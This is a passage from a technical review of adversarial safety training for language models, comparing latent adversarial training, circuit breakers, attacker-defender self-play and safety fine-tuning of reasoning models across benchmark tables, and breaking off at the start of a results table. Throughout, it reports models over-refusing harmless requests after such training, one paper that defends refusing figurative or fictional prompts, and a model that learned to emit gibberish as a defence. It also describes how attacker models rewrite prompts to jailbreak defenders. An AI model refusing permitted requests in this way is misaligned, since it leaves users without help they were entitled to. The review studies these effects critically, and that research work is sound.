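Circuit breakers are a related defence that also works on activations, but they do not train against attacks. Zou and colleagues use two sets of text, a harmful set $x_s$ and a retain set $x_r$ of material the model should handle as before. With $r_0$ and $r_\theta$ for the activations of the original and the changed model, the loss is

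$$c_s\,\max\big(0,\cos(r_0(x_s),r_\theta(x_s))\big)+c_r\,\|r_0(x_r)-r_\theta(x_r)\|_2 .$$

The first term is zero once the activations on harmful text are at right angles to the original ones, which usually stops the model from continuing coherently. The second keeps activations on the retain set close to their original values. During training, the weighting shifts from the first term to the second.

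On Llama 3 8B, circuit breakers cut the average success rate across ten tests, nine of them attacks, from 38.1% to 3.8%. The MT-Bench score fell from 8.05 to 8.00, and the average over standard benchmarks fell from 68.8 to 68.3. Zou and colleagues also reported that a model called Cygnet reached 71.9 on the same average. Cygnet combined circuit breakers with other changes to the model, so its higher score doesn't show that circuit breakers raise accuracy.

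### The collapse on harmless prompts

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, tested LAT and circuit breakers on newer models, as baselines for their own method of training an attacker and defender together:

| Model | Defence | HarmBench attacks that succeed | Safe XSTest prompts answered | AlpacaEval win rate |
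|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | none | 25.9% | 92.4% | 24.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | LAT | 2.3% | 0.4% | 9.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | circuit breakers | 10.5% | 93.6% | 25.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | none | 27.8% | 94.8% | 35.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | LAT | 2.5% | 55.2% | 32.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | circuit breakers | 28.9% | 95.2% | 35.5% |

After LAT, the Llama model answered only one of XSTest's 250 safe prompts. It was nearly always safe because it refused nearly everything that looked even slightly like a harmful request. But it complied with 82.4% of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts, which are written like jailbreaks, so a researcher who used only that test would have missed most of the over-refusal.

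These figures show that LAT can fail badly, but better settings might have prevented the collapse on Llama. Liu and colleagues, who were comparing LAT with their own method, describe LAT and circuit breakers as sensitive to details such as which layers to modify. Sheshadri and colleagues likewise found that the choice of data, layers and perturbation size mattered. Settings may also explain why circuit breakers preserved the Qwen model's abilities but barely improved its safety.

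The XSTest scores for circuit breakers should also be read with caution, because Zou and colleagues put XSTest prompts in their retain set. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) found that removing those prompts from training reduced compliance slightly for Llama and drastically for Mistral, which had learned to produce gibberish as a defence. If Liu and colleagues kept the original retain set, their scores of 93.6% and 95.2% are probably too favourable.

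*Adversarial Game Defense*, or AGD, adjusts the model's activations while it is writing and leaves its parameters unchanged. Two small networks compute the adjustments, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, and a safety-tuned copy of the model then influences the choice of words. Pan, Tian and colleagues (2025) reported that AGD cut average attack success on Llama 2 from 15.5% to 0.5%. MT-Bench fell by 6%, but Just-Eval, in which a judge rates qualities such as clarity and depth, rose by 9%, so it is unclear whether overall quality fell. With the safety-tuned copy alone, MT-Bench fell by 12%, so the adjustments seem to have made that drop smaller.

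### Why a knowledge benchmark can miss this

The R2D2 model scored 61.7% on MMLU, slightly above Zephyr's 60.3%, while refusing more than half of the simple harmless requests. Xhonneux and colleagues attribute this mismatch to MMLU scripts usually leaving out the chat template, the markers that software normally puts around each message to show that a user is speaking. Safety training may have little effect without the template.

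The scoring can also hide refusals. Some tests only compare the probabilities a model gives to the listed options, without having it write an answer. Suppose a model would begin its reply with "Sorry" 97% of the time, and gives the correct option, B, a probability of 2% and the other options 1% between them. The script marks the model correct, although a user would almost always have seen a refusal.

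Adding the template does not fully solve the problem, because exam questions don't look much like harmful requests. With the template, the R2D2 model refused 5.4% of MMLU questions (308 of 5,700) but 57.5% of the harmless commands.

The same gap appears with defences that only change the prompt. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) tested two such defences on diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage at once instead of writing word by word. The defended models refused fewer than 1% of questions in science, mathematics and coding, but their refusal rates on XSTest rose by 8 and 16 percentage points.

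### Over-refusal in more recent work

More papers now report compliance alongside attack success, though the measurements can be weak. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, uses 1,000 ordinary instructions but only 50 XSTest prompts, so the standard error on XSTest can reach 7 percentage points. The paper also detects refusals by keyword, which would count gibberish as compliance.

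*CHASE* (2026) breaks down refusals by prompt category for a model trained against attacks found by reinforcement learning. The model complied with more than 60% of XSTest prompts in the factual categories but only 24% of those using figurative language, and it refused most prompts about fictional characters or games. The paper defends this pattern as a strength because real jailbreaks often use fiction and role-play. That argument is weak for XSTest because its prompts are harmless as written, and a model that refuses harmless figures of speech has mostly learned a shortcut.

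*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) audited 21 finished models and found almost no correlation (−0.03) between how often they refused harmless requests and how often they complied with harmful ones. Refusal rates for harmless requests ranged from 0.26% to 40.7%. With only 21 models, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.46 to 0.41, so a moderate relationship remains possible. The models also differ in many ways besides their safety training.

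### Whether larger models pay less

Larger models appear to gain more from adversarial training. Howe and colleagues trained text classifiers with between 8 million and 909 million parameters against random additions to the text, then tested them with stronger, optimised attacks. The attacks' success rate fell below 25% after four rounds of training for classifiers above 100 million parameters, but was still near 70% after ten rounds for the smaller classifiers. These results do not show whether larger models lose less accuracy on ordinary inputs.

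Liu and colleagues provide more direct evidence. As another baseline, they trained four chat models by reinforcement learning on a fixed set of prompts, rewarding them for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. The table shows the models' scores before and after this training. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit.

| Model | MMLU | IFEval | AlpacaEval win rate | Safe XSTest prompts answered |
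|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65.5 → 65.4 | 63.4 → 43.8 | 21.1 → 13.3 | 87.2 → 93.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7 → 71.7 | 74.3 → 63.9 | 33.4 → 22.9 | 94.8 → 96.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 78.9 → 78.9 | 80.4 → 68.5 | 36.9 → 22.5 | 95.6 → 96.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.0 → 68.1 | 77.3 → 59.6 | 24.7 → 21.9 | 92.4 → 98.4 |

Model size had no consistent effect. Among the Qwen models, the smallest lost the most on IFEval, but the largest lost the most on AlpacaEval. MMLU scores hardly changed for any of them. Compliance on XSTest rose, probably because the reward penalised refusals of harmless prompts, so an over-refusal test would also not have shown the losses on IFEval and AlpacaEval.

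The safety objective may not be the main cause of these losses, because the training setup also made models write out hidden reasoning before each answer. When Liu and colleagues removed that requirement from their co-training method, the Qwen models lost less than two points on IFEval. Mixing in ordinary prompts with answers generated by the original model fully restored the AlpacaEval scores of the 3B and 7B Qwen models and raised the 14B model's score to 35.5. The added data made the 3B and 7B models easier to attack on three of four jailbreak tests, but did not make the 14B model easier to attack overall.

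## Experiments on reasoning models: when safety fine-tuning lowers accuracy

Training chat models to resist attacks often left their knowledge scores unchanged but made them refuse harmless requests or write worse answers. Reasoning models can also lose accuracy on the tests, because fine-tuning on refusals can disrupt the long chain of steps they work through before each answer. Much of the evidence comes from safety fine-tuning without attacks, but it is relevant to adversarial training, which often uses refusals as target answers too.

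### The Safety Tax experiment

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, measured the loss of accuracy in a simplified version of the process behind DeepSeek-R1, in which a developer trains an ordinary instruction-following model first to reason and then on safety data. The team carried out only the safety stage, starting from s1.1-32B, a reasoning model that others had built from Qwen-32B-Instruct. They fine-tuned the whole model for five passes over 1,000 harmful questions with safe answers.

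They used two datasets. In DirectRefusal, which they built, the reasoning before every refusal is the same sentence, "I should not answer this question!" In SafeChain, an existing dataset from which they drew 1,000 examples, the reasoning is several paragraphs long and covers who might be asking, which rules apply and how to decline. Neither dataset contains jailbreaks, so this was not adversarial training. Neither run included ordinary tasks.

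| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B-Instruct, before reasoning training | 16.67 | 40.40 | 65.20 | 40.76 | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B | 40.00 | 58.59 | 91.60 | 63.40 | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B + DirectRefusal | 13.33 | 35.35 | 48.80 | 32.49 | 0.8% |
| s1.1-32B + SafeChain | 30.00 | 51.52 | 87.40 | 56.31 | 30.8% |

MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition-style mathematics problems. The last column gives the share of 1,000 harmful questions that received a harmful answer, as classified by another model.

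DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers, but it lowered average accuracy by 31 points, leaving it below that of the chat model that had never been trained to reason. SafeChain halved harmful answers and lowered accuracy by 7 points. Both runs used the same number of examples and the same settings, so the loss depends heavily on what the safety examples look like. The comparison doesn't show which feature matters, because the datasets differ in their questions, in the length and variety of the reasoning, and in who wrote it. The harmfulness test also favours DirectRefusal, because both take their questions from the same collection.

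Huang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training. But one of their results doesn't fit a trade-off, because the model lost accuracy without becoming safer. LIMO32B, another reasoning model built from the same Qwen model, lost 8 points on GPQA after SafeChain training, while its rate of harmful answers went from 29.5% to 30.5%. A DeepSeek model of the same size lost only 1 point on GPQA with SafeChain, and the team suspected this was because another DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain answers.

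### Training answers that do not resemble the model's own

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, tested that suspicion. They asked the model they were about to train, s1.1-7B, to restate the reasoning and the answer of each safety example in its own words. They kept the original wherever the new version ran past 5,000 tokens or commented on the task instead of doing it. Then they fine-tuned the model on the rewritten examples. (Work on prompt injection uses a related idea, self-generated labels.)

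Before safety training, the model averaged 57.8% on four reasoning and knowledge benchmarks and gave safe responses to 38.3% of harmful prompts. The table shows the results after training on three datasets.

| Safety dataset | Accuracy, original answers | Accuracy, rewritten answers | Safe responses, original | Safe responses, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 99.5% | 96.3% |
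| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 98.4% | 98.4% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 98.4% | 98.1% |

Rewriting recovered 30 of the 39 points lost with DirectRefusal and 21 of the 37 lost with R1-ACT, but only 3 of the 17 lost with STAR-1. Every model remained at least 9 points below its starting accuracy. In a further experiment with the training set fixed at 600 DirectRefusal examples, increasing the rewritten share from none to all raised accuracy from 29.0% to 66.4%. The trained model's solutions to mathematics problems also became more like the original model's. This is weak evidence about the cause, since a model that stops solving problems will also write differently.

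Part of any measured change could come from the length of replies. When a reasoning model restates a one-sentence thought, the result is probably longer, so rewriting may change length as well as style. The tests also cut replies off at 5,000 tokens. The untrained s1.1-7B scored only 28.7% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test, while a Qwen chat model of the same size scored 57.4%, so the limit probably truncated many of the reasoning model's answers.

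In *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment*, Shen, Fu and colleagues (2026) give evidence against the explanation. They trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on 1,000 jailbreaks, each paired with an analysis of the attack and a refusal, and varied which model wrote the analyses and refusals. Before training, the model scored 82.0% on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems. Its score rose to 85.4% when the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the training answers and to 84.4% when a large Qwen model did. When the 7B model wrote its own, the score fell to 80.5%, and the model became only slightly safer. Training on another model's answers therefore does not always reduce accuracy, and a model can lose accuracy when trained on its own.

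### Answers too short to keep the habit of reasoning

DirectRefusal teaches a model to think for one sentence and stop, a habit that might carry over to mathematics. The evidence for this is mixed. Shen and colleagues also trained their DeepSeek model on the older datasets, using 1,000 examples from each. DirectRefusal lowered the model's average on five benchmarks from 64.7 to 59.9. STAR-1, whose answers reason from written safety policies, lowered it further, to 57.4. If short reasoning were the main problem, DirectRefusal should have lowered the average more than STAR-1 did.

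They also removed the analyses from their own training data and kept only the final refusals. The model trained on this data still scored 82.6% on GSM8K, about the same as before training. But GSM8K is easy for these models, and DirectRefusal had lowered accuracy on it by only 3 points, compared with 13 on GPQA. A GPQA score for the refusal-only model would have been more informative.

The evidence for a link is better in reinforcement learning, where the model sets the length of its own reasoning. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* describes early runs that used only harmful prompts and a reward for safe answers. The reward soon stopped rising, replies became much shorter, and the model began refusing harmless questions. A brief refusal earned the full reward, so longer reasoning earned nothing extra. Adding harmless prompts, with a reward for helpful answers, made the reasoning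 longer again.

### Supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning might protect accuracy because the model trains on answers it wrote itself, often with a KL penalty. In *Beyond SFT*, Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025) compared it with supervised fine-tuning on the same STAR-1 prompts. The supervised models learned to reproduce the STAR-1 answers. In the reinforcement-learning runs, a general reward model scored the answers that the trained model wrote. Neither method used attacks or rewarded correct solutions to ordinary problems.

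| Model | Safety training | GPQA Diamond | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | none | 49.24 | 92.00 | 46.30 | 30.52 |
| | supervised | 47.54 | 91.80 | 46.88 | 31.87 |
| | reinforcement | 49.68 | 92.30 | 49.53 | 32.14 |
| Qwen3-8B | none | 59.53 | 96.40 | 74.22 | 40.57 |
| | supervised | 59.79 | 95.50 | 74.69 | 42.55 |
| | reinforcement | 58.33 | 96.40 | 75.16 | 44.11 |

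On the DeepSeek model, supervised training lowered the GPQA score from 49.24 to 47.54, while the score after reinforcement learning was 49.68. Jia and colleagues present this as evidence that reinforcement learning preserves reasoning. On Qwen3-8B, however, supervised training gave the higher GPQA score. Reinforcement learning gave the higher score on all three mathematics tests for both models and made both models safer than supervised training did, so it looks like the better method here. Its advantage in accuracy is small, though, and supervised training on STAR-1 barely reduced accuracy overall.

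The choice of safety data mattered much more. Supervised training on another dataset, R2D-R1, reduced Qwen3-8B's AIME 2024 score from 74.22 to 60.05 and its GPQA score from 59.53 to 51.83. The training used only one pass through the data because longer training had damaged reasoning further.

Jia and colleagues argue that supervised training made the DeepSeek model explore fewer approaches and so reason worse. They measured how uncertain the model was about the next token at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", where a reasoning model may change course. In solutions to AIME 2024 problems, the average was 3.12 for the original model, 2.73 after supervised training and 3.00 after reinforcement learning. But the supervised model did slightly better than the original on AIME 2024.

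Sun and colleagues provide a second comparison, since they tested both supervised training on STAR-1 and reinforcement learning with a single safety reward as baselines for their own method. Two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO, both lowered accuracy at every model size, by 0.9 to 3.8 points on average over five benchmarks. The 7B model scored 65.50 before training, 61.75 after GRPO and 61.46 after supervised training on STAR-1. Reinforcement learning had a clearer advantage for the 14B model, which scored 72.49 with it and 68.70 with STAR-1. Reinforcement learning may therefore reduce the loss of accuracy, but it does not reliably prevent it.

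### The amount of training

The same safety data have affected accuracy very differently across studies. Supervised training on STAR-1 lowered the average accuracy of a 7B model by 17.1 points in tests by Xie and colleagues, 7.3 in tests by Shen and colleagues and 4.0 in tests by Sun and colleagues. Jia and colleagues found no change in the average of the four benchmarks. The studies used different benchmarks, and Xie and colleagues trained s1.1-7B while the other three teams trained a DeepSeek model. The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters, also differed. Xie and colleagues used a rate ten times that of Jia and colleagues, both with five passes through the data.

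Other results also suggest that much of the accuracy lost in heavy safety training comes from examples that add little safety. Xie and colleagues found that only ten DirectRefusal examples raised the share of safe responses from 38% to 89%, and 1,000 examples raised it to 99.5%. As they increased the number of original examples through sets of 100, 300 and 600, reasoning accuracy fell from 56.6% to 16.4%.

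Using fewer examples doesn't prevent over-refusal, however. The original model answered all of XSTest's safe prompts, but after DirectRefusal training it answered only about half, whether it was trained on ten examples or 1,000. After R1-ACT training, it answered 81% with the full training set and 44% with ten examples. The full set includes harmless requests with helpful answers, while the ten examples were all harmful requests. A few refusals seem to be enough to teach a model to refuse, but it needs harmless examples to learn which requests to answer.

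Xie and colleagues also tried fine-tuning only a small set of added parameters, leaving the original ones fixed. With rewritten DirectRefusal answers, this gave 98.7% safe responses and 59.2% accuracy, slightly above the original 57.8%. This was their only training run that combined high safety with no measured loss of accuracy. The matching run with the original answers did not change the safety scores at all, so that training apparently had no effect and cannot show how much the rewriting contributed.

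### Three methods that report little or no tax

TARS, the method from *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, starts with brief supervised training on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, followed by reinforcement learning on 2,000 harmful and harmless prompts. It is partly adversarial, because up to 800 of the harmful prompts came from attacks on the model after the supervised stage, but these prompts stayed fixed during reinforcement learning. A moderation service scores answers to harmful prompts for safety, and a preference model scores answers to harmless ones for helpfulness. The training does not check whether a solution is correct.

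The paper reports that TARS sometimes improved on its starting model in unrelated tasks. That model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, is a chat model without reasoning training, so learning to reason could explain the improvement. The tests by Sun and colleagues are more relevant because they started from DeepSeek reasoning models. With TARS, the average score rose from 45.94 to 46.04 at 1.5 billion parameters, but fell from 65.50 to 63.49 at 7 billion and from 73.35 to 72.58 at 14 billion. Sun and colleagues were comparing TARS with their own method, so they may not have used the best settings for TARS.

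AdvSafe, the method of Shen and colleagues, trains models on adversarial prompts. An attacker model rewrites each of 1,000 harmful requests until DeepSeek-V3.2 complies. DeepSeek-V3.2 then writes an analysis of the request's real aim, how that aim is hidden and why a model should refuse, and ends with a refusal. Light supervised fine-tuning then trains other models on these examples. The attacks target DeepSeek-V3.2 rather than the model in training, so they do not adapt to that model as it trains. The data contains no ordinary tasks, and training uses no task reward.

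On the 7B DeepSeek model, AdvSafe cut the average attack success rate from 66.7% to 6.7%, while average accuracy went from 64.73 to 65.17. The analyses account for most of the safety gain, since training on the same jailbreaks with refusals alone lowered the success rate only to 62.6%. The 0.6B and 1.7B Qwen3 models lost 6.1 and 3.1 points of accuracy. Shen and colleagues think this is because Qwen3 models adapt less easily to DeepSeek's style of reasoning, but size must also matter, because the 4B and 8B Qwen3 models kept their average accuracy. More seriously, the paper reports no test of over-refusal, even though every training example ends in a refusal.

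Sun and colleagues' method, SAVeR², protects performance on ordinary tasks most directly, by rewarding correct solutions to mathematics and coding problems. Its safety prompts include jailbreaks collected from the internet, so its training is also partly adversarial, with fixed attacks. GPT-4o scores each response to a harmful prompt on four criteria: whether the reasoning assesses safety, whether the whole response is harmless, whether the reasoning and answer agree, and whether the answer offers useful alternatives. The method also rewards helpful answers to harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

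The method also changes safety updates that would harm reasoning. Let $g_s$ and $g_r$ be the gradients of the safety loss and the reasoning loss. If their dot product is negative, a step that improves safety makes reasoning worse. The method then replaces $g_s$ with

$$\tilde g_s = g_s - \frac{g_s\cdot g_r}{\|g_r\|^2}\,g_r ,$$

which is perpendicular to $g_r$. To a first approximation, the safety part of the update then leaves the reasoning loss unchanged. For example, if $g_r = (1, 0)$ and $g_s = (-0.6, 0.8)$, the new safety gradient is $(0, 0.8)$.

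This protection covers only the reasoning problems used to compute $g_r$. Before computing $g_r$, the method discards the candidate problems that conflict most with safety, to avoid weakening the safety update. The skills most at risk may therefore get the least protection, which is one possible reason for the 7B model's six-point drop on one coding benchmark.

The average score rose from 45.94 to 47.39 for the 1.5B model and from 73.35 to 73.84 for the 14B model, but fell slightly for the 7B model. Since the training also rewarded mathematics and coding, these gains do not show that safety training improves reasoning. When Sun and colleagues left out the reasoning data, the 7B model scored 90.6 instead of 93.1 on MATH-500 and 30.1 instead of 33.7 on the coding benchmark. They did not report results for a model trained on the reasoning tasks alone.

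Including harmless prompts in the fine-tuning data had a larger effect on over-refusal. The 7B model refused an average of 47.7% of harmless requests across three tests when trained without these prompts and 22.3% when trained with them. The original DeepSeek model refused 4.7%. A user would probably notice the increase in refusals more than the change of less than a point in average reasoning accuracy.

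### Gains and losses compared with the noise

Shen and colleagues used one answer to each of AIME's 30 problems, so a single problem changes their five-benchmark average by 0.67 points. The 7B model's average gain of about 0.4 points is smaller than that. The table shows how much their other results depend on AIME.

| Model trained with AdvSafe | Change in average accuracy | Change without AIME |
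|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | +2.7 | +2.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | +0.4 | −0.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | +1.4 | +1.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | +4.3 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | −6.1 | −7.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | −3.1 | −3.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | +0.3 | −0.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | +0.5 | −1.8 |

Without AIME, three of the six gains become losses. The 14B model's gain nearly disappears, because it came mostly from solving 23 AIME problems instead of 17. That 20-point increase is uncertain, since the 95% interval for the difference is about ±23 points if the two scores are independent.

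The same calculation supports the main result of Huang and colleagues. DirectRefusal lowered their model's accuracy by 23 points on GPQA, where the interval is about 10 points either way, and by 43 points on MATH-500. The loss from SafeChain is less certain. Accuracy fell on all three benchmarks, but the 7-point drop on GPQA is within the noise and the 4-point drop on MATH-500 only just exceeds it. In the study by Jia and colleagues, the 2.1-point difference on GPQA between supervised and reinforcement learning amounts to about four questions.

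Larger tests such as GSM8K can detect smaller changes. After AdvSafe training, Qwen3-0.6B lost 10.5 points on GSM8K and the Llama-based DeepSeek model gained 6.7. Both changes are well outside the interval of 3 to 4 points. The gain may not reflect better reasoning, because Shen and colleagues cut GSM8K replies off at 4,096 tokens. Their training examples average only about 200 tokens of reasoning, so the model may have learned to reason more briefly and finish more answers within the limit.

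## Experiments that train an attacker and a defender together

A defender trained on a fixed set of jailbreaks may learn to resist those jailbreaks and few others. Co-training also updates an attacker model, so the attacks change as the defender improves. This could hurt or help performance on ordinary tasks. Stronger attacks may push the defender to refuse more, but an attacker can also write harmless prompts that look dangerous, which gives the defender practice in telling them from harmful ones.

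### One model in both roles

In Self-RedTeam, the method of Liu and colleagues, a single model plays both attacker and defender. The attacker receives a seed prompt and rewrites it. The rewrite should make a harmful seed harder to recognise and a harmless seed look suspicious, without changing whether the prompt is harmful. The defender sees only the rewritten prompt, but it also receives some harmful and harmless seeds that haven't been rewritten. Each role writes out reasoning that the other can't see. Half of the 26,000 seeds are harmless.

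A classifier called WildGuard judges whether the prompt was harmful, whether the response was harmful and whether the response was a refusal. The defender earns one reward for a harmless response and another for refusing harmful prompts and only those. If each reward is worth 1 point, the totals are:

| Prompt | Defender's response | Harmlessness | Correct refusal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| harmful | refusal | +1 | +1 | 2 |
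| harmful | safe answer that does not refuse | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| harmful | harmful answer | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| harmless | harmless answer | +1 | +1 | 2 |
| harmless | refusal | +1 | −1 | 0 |

The attacker receives the negative of each total, which makes the game zero-sum. Smaller rewards outside the game encourage both roles to use the right format and encourage the attacker to preserve the seed's intent.

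On harmless prompts, these rewards penalise over-refusal but don't measure the quality of the answer. A careless one-line answer earns the same 2 points as a thorough one, so the game itself doesn't train the model to keep writing well.

### What the equilibrium theorem guarantees

Liu and colleagues prove that the defender is safe at a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can do better by changing only its own. The theorem assumes a simplified game in which an unsafe response earns the defender −1 and a safe one earns at least 0. A plain refusal earns exactly 0 because it is safe but unhelpful.

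The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the defender at equilibrium gives an unsafe response to some prompt $x_0$. An attacker could then send $x_0$ every time, giving the defender an average reward of −1. The equilibrium attacker must do at least as well, so the defender's average reward at equilibrium is also −1. But the defender could get 0 against the same attacker by refusing everything, so this is not an equilibrium.

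"Safe" here means safe according to the reward model, and the theorem doesn't show that training reaches an equilibrium or that the defender is useful. *The Attacker in the Mirror* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) points out that refusing everything can itself be an equilibrium. Suppose the attacker sends only prompts for which no response earns more than 0. The defender then gains nothing by answering, and the attacker can't push a refusing defender below 0, so neither has a reason to change.

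This objection has less force against the rewards used in training, which give a defender that refuses everything 2 points on harmful prompts but 0 on harmless ones. The attacker would do best to send it harmless prompts, and the defender would then gain by answering them. *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) also removes the problem by using a stricter kind of equilibrium, in which the defender must respond optimally to every possible prompt, including those the attacker never sends. Refusing everything fails this requirement if any prompt has an answer that earns more than a refusal. But none of these results covers answer quality or tasks outside the game, such as mathematics.

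### Why answer quality fell and recovered

Liu and colleagues compared several versions of the training on Qwen2.5-14B to find out how it affected ordinary conversation. The "defender only" runs are the baseline with fixed prompts described earlier. The utility data were 30,000 ordinary, harmless prompts with answers from the original model, which then wrote reasoning to fit each answer.

| Training | AlpacaEval win rate | IFEval | WildJailbreak attacks that succeed | Harmless WildJailbreak prompts answered |
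|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 36.91 | 80.4 | 74.2% | 99.2% |
| defender only | 22.51 | 68.5 | 51.4% | 98.3% |
| self-play | 20.99 | 69.1 | 27.2% | 95.5% |
| self-play without hidden reasoning | 37.73 | 79.9 | 30.8% | 94.8% |
| defender only, with utility data | 35.50 | 74.6 | 50.5% | 98.8% |
| self-play, with utility data | 38.09 | 74.3 | 37.2% | 96.9% |

Self-play lowered the AlpacaEval win rate by 16 points, and training the defender alone lowered it by 14. The 2-point difference is within the noise, so the attacker accounts for little of the loss, if any. The requirement to write hidden reasoning accounts for much more, as it did for the IFEval losses described earlier. Self-play without hidden reasoning left AlpacaEval, like IFEval, close to its original level, even though it used no utility data and reduced attack success almost as much as self-play with hidden reasoning.

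Adding utility data raised the win rate after self-play from 20.99 to 38.09. That is 1.2 points above the original model's, too small a difference to show that co-training improved the answers. The IFEval score was still six points below its starting level. Attacks succeeded 37.2% of the time with the utility data, up from 27.2% without it.

The utility data in this experiment may mainly have repaired damage from the reasoning format, since they contained good answers written in that format. The result therefore does not establish that utility data protect a model from the side effects of adversarial training. A run with utility data but no hidden reasoning would help to separate the two effects. The smaller Qwen models show much the same pattern. Self-play lowered the 7B model's win rate from 33.4 to 20.7 with hidden reasoning, but only to 31.7 without it.

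By contrast, Llama-3.1-8B without hidden reasoning kept an AlpacaEval score of 23.3, close to the original 24.7, but answered only 52.8% of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts. It still answered 98.5% of the safe prompts in XSTest, so XSTest alone would not have revealed this problem. With hidden reasoning, it answered 85.2% of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts, but its AlpacaEval score fell to 17.7. Adding utility data raised these figures to 93.6% and 21.4.

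One possible reason is that Llama, as the attacker, refused to rewrite the seed in 25% of sampled attempts, compared with about 0.1% or less for the Qwen models. The defender may therefore have trained on fewer good examples of harmless prompts that look harmful.

### Later tests and the problem of shared parameters

Wen and colleagues retested the Qwen models that Liu and colleagues released, and their results broadly agree on conversation quality. After Self-RedTeam, the AlpacaEval win rate rose from 33.7 to 34.3 for the 7B model and from 38.1 to 42.5 for the 14B model. The 7B model's GPQA accuracy fell from 34.2% to 30.1%, which is within the noise for a test of that size.

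La Malfa and colleagues found a larger loss in the smallest model. On five reasoning and mathematics benchmarks, Self-RedTeam lowered the 3B model's average accuracy from 74.5% to 67.1% and the 7B model's from 85.0% to 81.8%, while the 14B model's rose from 87.4% to 87.8%. The drop at 3B is uncertain, because the paper gives a range of ±9.5 points for the trained model. Liu and colleagues had found almost no change for a 3B model on MMLU, GPQA and ARC-Challenge. But those are multiple-choice tests, while the five benchmarks La Malfa and colleagues used include GSM8K, on which a model usually has to write out its solution.

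La Malfa and colleagues blame the use of one set of parameters for both roles. If the defender resists an attack, the update makes the safe response more likely and the attack less likely, so the model moves away from attacks it can already handle instead of finding stronger ones. They instead freeze the original model and train a small set of added parameters for each role. This left average accuracy within a point of the original at all three model sizes.

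Their attackers were also stronger, succeeding against the original 3B and 7B models 35% and 24% of the time on 100 harmful requests, compared with 18% and 9% for Self-RedTeam's attackers. This supports the claim that sharing parameters weakens the attacker. It is weaker evidence that sharing parameters reduces accuracy, because freezing the original model also limits how much training can change it. The stronger attackers did not always produce a safer defender. At 14B, Self-RedTeam's defender resisted WildGuard's adversarial prompts slightly better, with 11.6% succeeding compared with 13.1%.

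### A game in which both players can lose

AdvGame, the method of Paulus and colleagues, uses separate models for the two roles. It also changes what each of them tries to achieve. One round works as follows:

1. The attacker writes two versions of a seed prompt. A judge model checks that each keeps the seed's original intent.
2. The defender writes two responses to each acceptable version.
3. The judge compares the two responses. For a harmless seed it prefers the more helpful and direct one. For a harmful seed it prefers the better deflection, which engages with the user and offers safe related information without giving what they asked for.
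4. The judge compares the attacker's two versions by looking at the defender's better response to each, using the opposite criterion.
5. Preference optimisation updates both models.

Let $o_\theta$ be the defender's probability of giving the preferred response divided by its probability of giving the rejected one, and let $o_{\text{ref}}$ be the same ratio for the original model. The defender's loss is

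$$\log\left(1+\left(\frac{o_{\text{ref}}}{o_\theta}\right)^{\beta}\right),$$

which falls as $o_\theta$ rises. A larger $\beta$ again means a stronger pull towards the original model. The defender responds without the added reasoning format that caused trouble in Self-RedTeam.

The opposite criterion in step 4 is the main departure from a zero-sum game. In a zero-sum game, the attacker would win whenever the defender did badly by the defender's own standard. Paulus and colleagues argue that this would make the attacker's job too easy, because it could win by provoking gibberish.

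As a simplified example, suppose the seed is harmful and the judge scores responses from 0 to 10. The defender gets 10 for a good deflection and 0 for either a harmful answer or a string of gibberish. A zero-sum attacker would benefit equally from either failure, and gibberish may be easier to provoke. AdvGame instead rewards the attacker for how fully the response complies with the request, so the attacker gets 10 for the harmful answer and 0 for the gibberish.

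When the seed is harmless, the attacker is rewarded if the defender deflects, and the defender is rewarded for answering helpfully. If the seed asks how to stop a frozen computer program, for example, the attacker succeeds only by wording the question so that the defender treats it as dangerous and deflects. Training therefore keeps producing harmless prompts that the current defender treats as suspicious, and rewards the defender for answering them.

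Self-RedTeam also rewards its attacker when the defender refuses a harmless prompt, but its classifier gives a clear and complete answer the same reward as a poor one. The judge in AdvGame can rate the better answer higher. AdvGame's training therefore rewards helpfulness directly, which could improve ordinary answers even without any attacks.

### What "more helpful" means in the results

In their abstract, Paulus and colleagues describe the defender as "simultaneously more helpful and more resilient to adversarial attacks". In their plain-language summary, they claim more modestly that it stays just as helpful on normal questions. The table gives the main results, including those on IFBench, another test of instruction-following.

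| | Qwen2.5-7B, original | Qwen2.5-7B, AdvGame | Llama-3.1-8B, original | Llama-3.1-8B, AdvGame |
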